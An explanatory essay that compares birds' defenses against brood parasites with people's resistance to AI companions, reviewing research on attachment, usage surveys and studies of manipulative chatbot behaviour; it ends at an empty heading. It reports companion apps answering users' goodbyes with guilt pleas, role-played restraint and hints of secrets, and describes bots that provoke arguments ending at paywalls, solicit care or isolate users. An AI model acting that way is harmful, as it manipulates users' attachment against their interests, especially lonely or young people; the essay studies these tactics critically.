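# What host defenses against brood parasites suggest about resisting AI systems that exploit social attachment

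## Brood parasites, their hosts and AI companions

Brood parasites are animals that leave their eggs or young for other animals, called hosts, to raise. Biologists have found this habit in insects, fishes and birds. About 1 percent of bird species never raise their own young, according to *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites* (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014). The review counts seven separate origins of the habit, in cuckoos, cowbirds, finches, honeyguides and ducks.

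Some hosts have evolved ways to recognize and reject a brood parasite, while others feed the parasite until it can feed itself. Biologists can partly explain this difference because they can swap eggs between nests, show hosts a stuffed cuckoo and count the young that survive. That makes hosts a useful comparison for how people might resist AI companions (conversational AI systems built or used for a continuing emotional relationship) when those systems exploit the user's attachment.

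### One egg in a reed warbler's nest

The common cuckoo breeds across Europe and Asia. One of its regular hosts is the reed warbler, a small brown bird that weaves a cup-shaped nest among reed stems. A female cuckoo watches from a perch while a pair of warblers builds its nest. Once they have started laying, she waits until the nest is unguarded, then glides down, takes one of their eggs in her bill, lays her own and leaves. The visit lasts about ten seconds.

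A female cuckoo has reason to hurry, because warblers that catch her near the nest will mob her, approaching, calling and attacking. Her barred underside gives her some protection, since it looks like a sparrowhawk's and makes small birds hesitate. Taking an egg may also save time. For *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*, researchers filmed cuckoos laying in nests that held no eggs, one to five eggs, or a blue stick. Laying time varied with the contents of the nest, and the researchers concluded that biting an egg helps the female lay faster.

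The cuckoo's egg is a little larger than the warblers' own but has similar colors and speckling. Common cuckoos fall into genetically distinct races, each with eggs that match those of its favored host. This resemblance evolved because hosts threw out the eggs that matched poorly.

The cuckoo usually hatches first. Within a day or two, still naked and blind, it lifts each remaining egg or nestling onto its back and pushes it out of the nest. It does this even to other cuckoos. *Quintuple parasitism of a great reed warbler nest by common cuckoos* describes a nest in Hungary that held three host eggs and five cuckoo eggs, one of them buried in the lining. One cuckoo hatched and ejected every other egg except the buried one. Eleven days later it was alone in the nest and in good condition.

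A cuckoo chick stays in a reed warbler's nest for nearly three weeks, and its foster parents keep feeding it insects for a couple of weeks after it leaves, by which time it weighs several times as much as either of them. The warblers raise none of their own young from that nest and lose the weeks in which they could have started another.

### Parasites that share the nest

Some brood parasites grow up beside the host's chicks instead of emptying the nest. They include the cowbirds of the Americas and the great spotted cuckoos raised in magpie nests. Brown-headed and shiny cowbirds benefit from the company because parents bring more food to a bigger brood, and the cowbird takes most of it. Sometimes the cowbird takes so much that its foster siblings starve, but in many nests some of them survive.

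Hosts of these parasites may therefore have more to lose by deserting a parasitized nest. A magpie that deserts a nest with a cuckoo in it may also be deserting its own chicks, whereas a warbler pair whose eggs have all been pushed out has none left to protect. Unlike the warbler, the magpie can also put up with the parasite and limit the damage. Biologists call this tolerance and distinguish it from resistance, which keeps the parasite out or gets rid of it. For example, great spotted cuckoos usually damage some of the magpie's eggs when they lay. Feeney and colleagues describe the magpie's large clutches as an adaptation to this, since parasitized magpies that lay more eggs raise more of their own young.

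### Four lines of defense

A host can defend itself before the parasite lays, at the egg stage, at the chick stage, and after the chick has left the nest but still begs for food.

The first point is the best one for the host to defend, because stopping the parasite from laying avoids nearly all the harm. Hosts mob adult parasites, sit tight on the nest to block them, or nest in places that parasites avoid. Living in a large colony or a cooperative group also lowers the risk. None of these defenses is certain to work. When shiny cowbirds came to lay in mockingbird nests in South America, the mockingbirds mobbed them on about 80 percent of visits, often brutally, but the cowbirds endured the attacks until they had laid.

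If a parasite's egg gets into the nest, the host needs two separate abilities. Recognition is telling a foreign egg or chick from its own, whether or not the host then acts. Rejection is acting on that recognition. Some hosts grasp the foreign egg and carry it off, or puncture it first if their bill is too small to grasp it whole. Others bury the egg in the nest lining, build a new nest on top of the whole clutch, or desert the nest. Egg rejection is common among hosts and is the part of the subject biologists know best.

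Hosts rarely reject chicks. Until the early 2000s many biologists doubted that any host did, and most hosts still seem to accept a chick that looks nothing like their own, even in species that throw out eggs with the wrong spots. But the superb fairy-wren of Australia abandons some cuckoo chicks, and its main cue is that the chick is alone in the nest. Gerygones, small Australasian songbirds, pick up newly hatched bronze-cuckoos and drop them out of the nest within hours, early enough to save some of their own brood. Even reed warblers desert some chicks that take abnormally long to fledge.

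Biologists know very little about the last stage. In their 2014 review, Feeney and colleagues could cite only one experimental study, on a South American bird called the baywing. Baywings kept feeding screaming cowbird fledglings, which look and sound like baywing young, while shiny cowbird fledglings, which resemble them less, were less likely to survive. The other evidence was a few anecdotes about foster families ignoring young cuckoos.

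### Attachment and caregiving

Psychologists describe two human tendencies that matter for the comparison. The attachment system is the tendency to seek closeness and comfort from particular others. Stress triggers it, as when a toddler who falls over runs to a parent or an adult with bad news phones a spouse. The caregiving system is the tendency to protect and comfort others who seem to be in need, as when the parent picks the toddler up.

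Attachment theory began with infants and the people who look after them. Psychologists later extended it to adult relationships, then to pets, celebrities and objects. They look for four signs of attachment: the person tries to stay close to the other, is distressed by separation, turns to the other for comfort, and draws enough security from the bond to do things alone.

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four signs. The evidence for closeness is good. Users of Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, rated their companion as closer than any person except a family member. The evidence for separation is also fairly good. After Replika's maker removed its erotic roleplay feature, users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion altogether than ChatGPT users' posts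 did after a comparable change to that product. De Freitas concedes that the evidence is tentative for the last sign, security that carries over into the rest of life.

A warbler feeding a cuckoo chick is giving care and, as far as anyone can tell, gets no comfort in return. The comparison therefore covers only half of what happens between a person and an AI companion, the half in which the companion's messages express loneliness or hurt and the user responds. It has no parallel for the other half, in which the companion soothes a user who is upset. Much of the benefit to users comes from being soothed, so a defense borrowed from birds could easily remove something the user has good reason to keep.

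### What AI companions are and who uses them

Some AI companions, including Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the Chinese system XiaoIce, are built for companionship. They offer a character who remembers the user, responds with sympathy and has no task to finish. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, and De Freitas notes that consumer apps of this kind typically monetize engagement. The link between time and money is not always direct, since under a flat subscription an extra hour of chat adds to the company's computing costs. But a user who comes back every night is more likely to renew. Someone who feels better after five minutes and closes the app for a month may have been served very well but be worth little to the company.

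De Freitas reserves the term "AI companion" for systems built to form relationships. The definition here also includes anything else that people use in that way, because a great deal of emotional conversation now happens on products sold for other purposes. These are mainly general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but they also include newer personal agents, which act for the user through email, shopping and other accounts. A drawback of the wider definition is that people's bonds with assistants are weaker on average. In research that De Freitas reviews, ChatGPT users placed their relationship with it below all their human relationships, including those with strangers.

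Estimates of how many people use AI in this way depend heavily on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that in February 2026, 10 percent of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent said they used them for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports higher use among young adults.

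*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger number, 27 percent of US adults who use the internet, based on a survey in May. It defines companion users broadly, as anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the first of which is amusement. Only a fifth of these people, or about 5 percent of online adults, had turned to AI when they were lonely. That is close to Pew's 4 percent for companionship, so the two surveys disagree less than their headlines suggest.

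The survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center is more useful for what it shows about its 1,000 respondents, whom the center found by screening 4,268 adults. Of these respondents, 31 percent considered their AI a friend, and 24 percent would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. In the previous six months, 83 percent had used ChatGPT for some purpose, 64 percent had used Gemini and 8 percent had used Character.AI. These surveys contain little about personal agents. The closest product on the Elon list is Alexa Plus, Amazon's assistant, which can also run errands online and which 6 percent had used.

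The newest figure for young people comes from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that a third had used AI as a companion. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had used AI companions had such a friendship too. Opinions of the companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with only 12 percent of the Poles who had one.

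American surveys of children spread even more widely than those of adults:

- Pew asked teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the autumn of 2025. For emotional support or advice, 12 percent had used a chatbot, and 16 percent had used one for casual conversation, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026).
- In March 2026, 37 percent of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is a little under a third of all children that age. This is from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children.
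- The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they felt stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, as reported in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

The press often cites an older and still higher figure. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72 percent of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

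Much of the difference between the surveys' figures probably comes from what each survey counted. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be okay. He would presumably count in the JED figure. It's unclear whether he would tell Pew that he gets emotional support from a chatbot, and few people would call what he has a relationship. The number of young people attached to an AI companion in the psychologists' sense must be smaller than any of these totals, and none of the surveys measures it directly.

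### The question

Which of the hosts' defenses have a workable counterpart among people, and under what conditions do those defenses work? Whether AI companions are parasites at all is a separate, open question, since some users are better off for having them. Natural selection shaped the cuckoo, and no warbler can change how cuckoos operate, whereas a company designs an AI companion and can quickly redesign it, by choice or on a government's order.

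## How parasitic chicks and AI companions obtain care

Reed warblers cannot directly tell how hungry their chicks are, so they judge by the chicks' begging. Chicks beg by opening their brightly colored mouths, called gapes, and by calling loudly and repeatedly. Parents bring more food when they see a larger area of gape or hear faster calling. This works well with their own young, because more chicks show more gapes and hungrier chicks call more.

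A cuckoo chick needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers but has only one mouth to show. The Cambridge zoologist Nicholas Davies reports in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (1999) that its foster parents still feed it at about the rate they would feed an average brood of their own.

### One chick that sounds like a brood

Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether the chick's size alone explained this. They replaced a warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers brought it less food than they brought a cuckoo chick, and only about as much as they would bring one warbler chick.

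Then the researchers played a cuckoo's begging calls through a loudspeaker, and the warblers fed the blackbird or thrush as much as they fed a cuckoo. A recording of a whole warbler brood had the same effect. To check whether noise alone caused the increase, the researchers also played recordings to warblers that were feeding ordinary broods. These warblers brought more food when they heard a cuckoo or a brood, but not when they heard a single warbler chick.

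A lone warbler chick calls about once every three seconds. A whole brood makes 3.6 calls a second, and a single cuckoo chick makes 5.6. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second, which would explain why they did badly without the loudspeaker.

In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) worked out how warblers respond to what they see and hear. According to an interview with Kilner in Sridhar's *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (2017), the team measured chicks' begging indoors, changed the number of young in wild nests, and counted the parents' feeding visits. They derived one equation that linked a chick's need to its begging and another that linked begging to the parents' response.

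The warblers used both signals, gape and calling, and the cuckoo makes up for its smaller gape by calling more. It probably calls faster than a real brood because, with only one mouth to show, it might not get enough food by calling at a brood's rate. Kilner and colleagues concluded that the cuckoo succeeds by exploiting the hosts' own responses and not simply by copying a brood. Kilner told Sridhar that they had wondered whether the chick had some special trick, but "it turns out they just tap into the existing rules."

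A warbler chick could in principle cheat in the same way, but in a nest of four it would do all the extra calling and share the extra food with its siblings. A cuckoo has no siblings left to share with. The cuckoo also gains more by passing for several chicks than for one very hungry chick. Parents gain little from feeding a single chick once it has had enough, so they have had no reason to evolve a response to greater demands from one chick. Four chicks can use much more food before they have had enough.

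A cuckoo chick doesn't push its foster parents as hard as it could. Warblers will work even harder, at least for a while, if researchers add chicks to the nest. Davies suggests that a chick gains nothing by demanding food faster than its foster parents can keep supplying it.

Cowbird chicks normally share the nest with the host's chicks and lack the cuckoo's trick. Rivers et al. (2014) studied cowbird chicks alone in the nests of Bell's vireo, a small American songbird, and found that they received less food than a normal vireo brood. So did chicks of the red-winged blackbird, a relative of the cowbird that raises its own young, even though they begged at least as intensely as the cowbirds. Being large and begging hard is therefore not enough for a lone chick to get as much food as a brood.

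### False mouths

The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick, which also ejects its nestmates, makes up for the missing mouths by displaying false ones. It has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing, which it quivers when it begs. The patches are very similar in color to its gape, according to Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005), in *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition*.

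Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda of Rikkyo University in Tokyo tested the hawk-cuckoo chicks' patches by covering them with black paint. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reported that the painted chicks got less food. The patches look only roughly like open mouths to a person, but a rough likeness seems to be enough in the dark nest. The common cuckoo chick adds calls and the hawk-cuckoo chick adds false mouths, and in both cases the host parents follow a rule that works for feeding their own young.

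### Whether the cuckoo's gape is a supernormal stimulus

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated version of a natural cue that draws a stronger response than the original. For example, researchers made a model egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than a herring gull's own, and the gulls found it more attractive than their real eggs.

Popular accounts often say that the cuckoo's huge red gape works on small birds in this way. *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (Noble, Davies and colleagues, 1999) tested the color by reddening the mouths of robin, dunnock and reed warbler nestlings, all from species that are common hosts of the cuckoo. Parents gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than the other chicks in the same nest. Reddening every mouth in a reed warbler brood did not raise the overall feeding rate either.

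That is strong evidence against a general preference for redder mouths, but birds see ultraviolet light and people do not, so a mouth that looks cuckoo-red to a researcher may look wrong to a warbler. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, raised this objection to the earlier experiments as a group. They modeled how the hawk-cuckoo's signals look to a bird and found them more visible than the mouths of its host's chicks, especially the wing patch, partly because the signals reflect more ultraviolet. They thought the colors could work as a supernormal stimulus but conceded that someone still had to test how hosts respond to the exaggeration. The only good experiment on the common cuckoo's gape counts against the popular claim.

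The common cuckoo chick's call is a better candidate for a supernormal stimulus, because it is faster than a real brood's. But in the loudspeaker experiment, a thrush chick got no more food with the cuckoo call playing than with a recording of an ordinary warbler brood. The call also fails to increase feeding by some birds. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo calls at barn swallow nests in northeastern China, where swallows only occasionally raise cuckoos. Contrary to the team's prediction that the swallows would bring more food, males made fewer visits than they did with no recording, and females made fewer when the calls came from cuckoos that reed warblers had raised.

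The experiment had two weaknesses. The cuckoo recordings were a few decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, and the team had recordings of only one cuckoo chick in a swallow nest, made on a phone. But the result is consistent with what Kilner found. A begging call works by matching a particular parent's feeding rule, so a call that works on reed warblers may not work on swallows.

### Hyper attachment and caregiving capture

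People also have rules for deciding whom to turn to and whom to look after. De Freitas argues that AI companions influence both decisions unusually strongly.

De Freitas scores each kind of thing people become attached to on seven features: whether it responds, seems to empathize, is available, seems to have an inner life, validates people's feelings, refrains from judging them and prompts them to care for it. A favorite object is always available but never responds. A celebrity has thoughts and feelings but doesn't know the fan exists. A dog responds, doesn't judge and needs looking after, but it can't understand an account of a bad day at work. A friend can understand it, but may be asleep or may blame the speaker. Only the AI companion has all seven features, which is why De Freitas calls it a "hyper attachment" object.

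This resembles the claim that the cuckoo's gape is supernormal, and it needs the same test. The gulls preferred the model to a real egg, whereas AI companions have beaten some of the natural alternatives but not the strongest ones. In the closeness ratings, family members still ranked above Replika. Its users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, but less than the loss of a pet. The companion therefore looks exaggerated compared with a voice assistant or a favorite brand, but not compared with a family member or a pet. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another, daily texting with a randomly chosen peer relieved it better than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

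In the more original part of his argument, De Freitas argues that companies that profit from engagement have a reason to let AI companions express needs of their own and direct them at the user. He calls the result caregiving capture. A user who wants to leave then has to give up a source of comfort and abandon someone who seems to need them. De Freitas suspects that older people who have lost a spouse or a pet are especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to care for. He also worries about adolescents, whose sensitivity to other people develops faster than their self-control.

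Two predictions follow, and both remain untested:

- If researchers make people more attached to a companion, for instance through repeated conversations or mutual confidences, its displays of distress should keep them talking for longer.
- Where companion use displaces time with other people, feelings of responsibility and guilt toward the AI should account for part of the displacement, even after researchers allow for how much comfort the user gets from it.

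The second prediction would distinguish De Freitas's account from the usual one. On his account, people have less care left for their friends because they have given it to the chatbot. The usual account is that people see less of their friends because the chatbot has already met their need for company.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas's main evidence for caregiving capture concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, by searching three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions. People said goodbye in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 percent of those in the other two sets. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half in some of the longest.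 So the people most involved with a chatbot are the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives the app an opportunity to respond.

The researchers then audited six of the most-downloaded companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time, and two people classified the 1,200 replies.

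PolyBuzz answered 59 percent of goodbyes with some form of emotional manipulation, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.ai 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent. Flourish never did. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the five apps that used manipulation, and including Flourish lowers the average to 31 percent.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. It was also the only one of the six apps without paid extras at the time. One app isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered, but it does show that a companion app can let people leave. The way an app makes money can't be the whole explanation, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet Chai manipulated users less than a quarter as often as the other two.

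### Which replies kept people talking

The audit used a simulated user, so De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the tactics work on people. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and was randomly assigned one of six replies. One was a plain farewell, and the other five each used a tactic from the audit. Participants could end the conversation with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

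The table shows how often each tactic appeared in the audit and what effect it had in the experiment. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
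| Fear of missing out | Hints at one more thing to tell | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer before the user goes | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Premature exit | Protests that the user is leaving already | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | Pleads that it exists only for the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
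| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |

Every tactic in the experiment kept people longer than the plain farewell did. The paper's most quoted result, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint at one more thing. It's so large partly because hardly anyone writes again after a plain farewell. The hint added less than a minute and a half to conversations with Jessie.

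The two most common tactics in the audit, protesting that the user was leaving too soon and pleading neglect, held people for the shortest time. A company that had tuned its replies to hold people would have used the hint far more often. De Freitas and colleagues do not know how the behavior arises, but they list training, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. They picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Users write many of Character.ai's characters, so some of these tactics there may come from a character's author rather than the company.

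A follow-up with 1,160 people tested whether the hint worked better after a longer chat. People who had chatted for five minutes stayed as long after the hint as people who had chatted for fifteen. This has little bearing on De Freitas's prediction about attachment, because ten extra minutes are hardly enough to form a relationship and the hint was about a secret rather than a need for care.

### Curiosity, anger and manners

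After leaving Jessie, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests people gave short, sharp answers. Enjoyment didn't help explain any of these effects, so people weren't staying for fun.

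Guilt did not explain why people stayed either, which is a problem for caregiving capture. If displays of need activate the caregiving system, the plea that Jessie existed only for the user should have worked well, and the people who stayed should have felt guilty about leaving. Instead, that plea was the least effective, and it seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would write next. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to be weak because it needs a closer relationship than anyone can form in 15 minutes. That is a fair defense, but De Freitas's later paper still relies on an experiment that did not find the mechanism the paper proposes.

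The participants' messages are more encouraging for the theory. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person kept writing after the manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. People were polite in 43 percent of the conversations, and in 54 percent of those with the plea of neglect. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight in the evening. The questionnaire had no scale for politeness or concern, so it could easily have missed a mild form of care.

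Manners may be the closest human parallel to the warblers' rule. A person who gets up to leave and hears "already?" is expected to say something kind. Between friends, this takes a minute and protects the friendship. The participants followed the same rule with a chatbot they had started using 15 minutes earlier and had no reason to expect to use again.

In a last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested what people think of such replies by showing 1,137 adults a single reply from a fictional app. People who read the restraint or the plea of neglect were much more inclined to give up the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. On a 100-point scale, the inclination to give up the app was 74 after the restraint and 70 after the plea, against 46 after a neutral reply. After the hint it was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply, even though people rated the hint as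 more manipulative. They noticed the manipulation but did not mind it, which in a host would count as recognizing the parasite without rejecting it. The hint was the most effective tactic and among the least resented, so a company that dropped only what its users complained about would keep it.

### Appeals for care in longer relationships

Jessie's users were all new to the chatbot. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, drew on people who had used their chatbots for longer. Its material included interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own conversations with Character.ai personas.

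A relationship-based deceptive pattern is a design that exploits people's impulse to build and tend relationships so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own. Seven such patterns are baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endlessly coaxing them to continue, soliciting their care, validating them excessively, and gaslighting them into doubting their own judgment.

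Soliciting care is the pattern closest to a chick's begging. One interviewee's companion would interrupt cheerful conversations with pleas not to abandon or forget it. Sometimes the interviewee comforted it. At other times they pressed the button that generates a different reply, then felt bad about erasing what it had written. The experiment with Jessie did not find this guilt, but De Freitas would expect it in a lasting relationship like this one. The interviewee's story is one person's account, and the paper's examples show that these patterns exist but not how common they are.

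Baiting has a more visible payoff for the company. Users described companions that started arguments by accusing the user of not really loving them. The argument used up the day's free messages, and the user had to pay or watch advertisements to finish it. Hiniker and colleagues can show that the accusation and the paywall occurred, but not that anyone at the company planned to combine them.

General-purpose chatbots also coax users. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often praised a question, answered it and then offered to do something further, such as suggesting more ways to cook potatoes. That offer serves the user if they want more suggestions, and the product if they don't. A user who wants them can accept, whereas a companion's accusation of disloyalty gives the user only an argument to settle. The definition depends on whose interest the design serves, which a transcript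 alone can't show in cases like this.

### Fixed signals and changing ones

A cuckoo chick has few signals. It has a gape and a call, and the hawk-cuckoo also has two patches of skin. Some chicks can adjust the call. Researchers in Australia moved bronze-cuckoo eggs from the nests of the bird's main host to those of a second host, a thornbill. The chicks all began with the call of the main host's young. Their calls then grew more varied and soon resembled those of thornbill chicks, because of how the foster parents responded. But a chick adjusts one call, for one pair of foster parents, in the few weeks before it can feed itself.

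A chatbot can change its wording, subject and apparent mood from one message to the next and from one user to the next. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which language models tailored persuasive messages to people's psychological profiles, and other research that traces chatbots' flattery to training on people's preferences. Their own studies did not test tailoring. The replies in the audit came after four exchanges with a stranger, and everyone in an experimental group got the same sentence. The extra minute or so therefore measures a fixed signal's effect on someone new. A plea that drew on months of a user's confidences might keep them in the chat much longer, or a user who had heard many such pleas might have learned to ignore them.

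The interviewee who sometimes comforted the companion and sometimes replaced its reply gave the system evidence of which pleas worked. If the company trains its model on such choices, users shape a companion's appeals much as thornbills shape a young cuckoo's call, except that the company can apply what it learns from one user to all the others.

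## Whether AI companions harm their users as parasites harm hosts

A parasite leaves its host worse off than the host would have been without it. Biologists can measure that loss by comparing nests with and without the parasite. Reed warblers lose their whole brood and magpies may lose only part of theirs, but both count as hosts because both raise fewer young.

The same test for an AI companion is whether its users end up worse off than they would have without it. This is harder to measure in people than in birds. Biologists can count a bird's gains and losses in surviving young, but a person may feel less lonely and also see less of their friends, and there is no agreed way to weigh the gain against the loss. The test also needs a comparison group that doesn't use AI, which several of the largest studies lack.

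### Relief from loneliness

The best-supported benefit is short-term relief from loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) first looked at what users wrote unprompted. About 5 percent of 3,201 conversations on a companion app contained a message expressing loneliness, and these conversations lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the others. Almost a fifth of Replika's App Store reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4 percent of ChatGPT's, and 89 percent of those Replika reviews were positive. The researchers warned that the positive reviews don't prove the apps help, since lonely people may give higher ratings.

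They then ran an experiment in which participants spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. Another group chatted with the AI but believed it was a person. The team recruited 601 people and analyzed only the 296 who passed a comprehension check, but found the same pattern when they included everyone.

In this experiment, the AI relieved loneliness as well as a human stranger did, and better than YouTube or sitting alone. People who used a companion every day for a week felt relief each day, but it didn't build up. De Freitas calls it acute and not durable. Temporary relief can still be worth having, as with a painkiller, but it also gives the user a reason to come back every day, which suits the company.

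A chatbot can more easily improve on sitting alone than on talking to a human peer. The peer did better in Li and colleagues' texting experiment, though it's unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and it might have been at a disadvantage if it didn't. But De Freitas also suggests that a peer, unlike a chatbot, may offer a way into a wider circle of people. Half an hour with a companion could therefore benefit someone who would otherwise have spent it alone, but be worse for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend.

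The benefit is harder to find over a few weeks. In a trial that De Freitas also reviews, Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit or harm, but it did have a comparison group that wasn't using AI.

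### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a much larger trial without such a group. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

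By the end of the trial, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialized very slightly less with other people. The researchers could not attribute either change to ChatGPT because everyone used it, and they note that holidays or the season could have had the same effect.

The trial is more informative about how the different versions compare. For the same amount of use, people who spoke with ChatGPT ended up a little less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, although this advantage faded among heavier users. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, which is some evidence against the simple view that intimate conversation creates dependence.

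People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were also lonelier at the end of the month, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The largest of these associations was with dependence, at 0.10 in the researchers' model, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk, and the analysis controlled only for how lonely they were at the start, not for what happened to them during the month. Someone whose partner left in the second week might well talk to ChatGPT more and also finish lonelier.

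"Heavy use" in this trial was also light by the standards of companion apps. The average participant spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Some Replika users talk to their companion for hours.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's warmth. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to or subtract from the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Adding it made the chatbot joke, claim feelings, confide in users and show a friend's interest in them. Subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. The team used five settings, from -1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

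The researchers enrolled 2,028 UK adults to each talk to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half discussed British politics. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The odds of doing so were about half as high among people in a parallel trial who had used the chatbot only once.

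The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They found it in 23 percent of participants. Because anyone's ratings drift up and down, some people would show it by chance, so the difference between versions is better evidence than the total. About 4 more people in every 100 showed the pattern with a warm version than with a cold one. When people had both a warm version and emotional conversations, the increase was about 9 in every 100. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis.

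But four weeks of using a warm chatbot did not detectably help or harm psychological health. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was zero to two decimal places. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), which could easily be due to chance.

The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had used the chatbot only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than suffered a direct harm. However, they did not randomly assign people to use the chatbot once or for a month, and they had no group that never used it.

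If this is parasitism, it is a very mild form. The warm chatbot made people more attached without measurably benefiting them, and their only clear loss was the time they spent using it. Biologists use a different word, commensalism, when one side gains and the other is unaffected.

Attachment was strongest at a setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behavior in the newer ones. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about +0.28. If that trend has continued, ordinary chatbots have been moving closer to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

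### Chatbots that always agree

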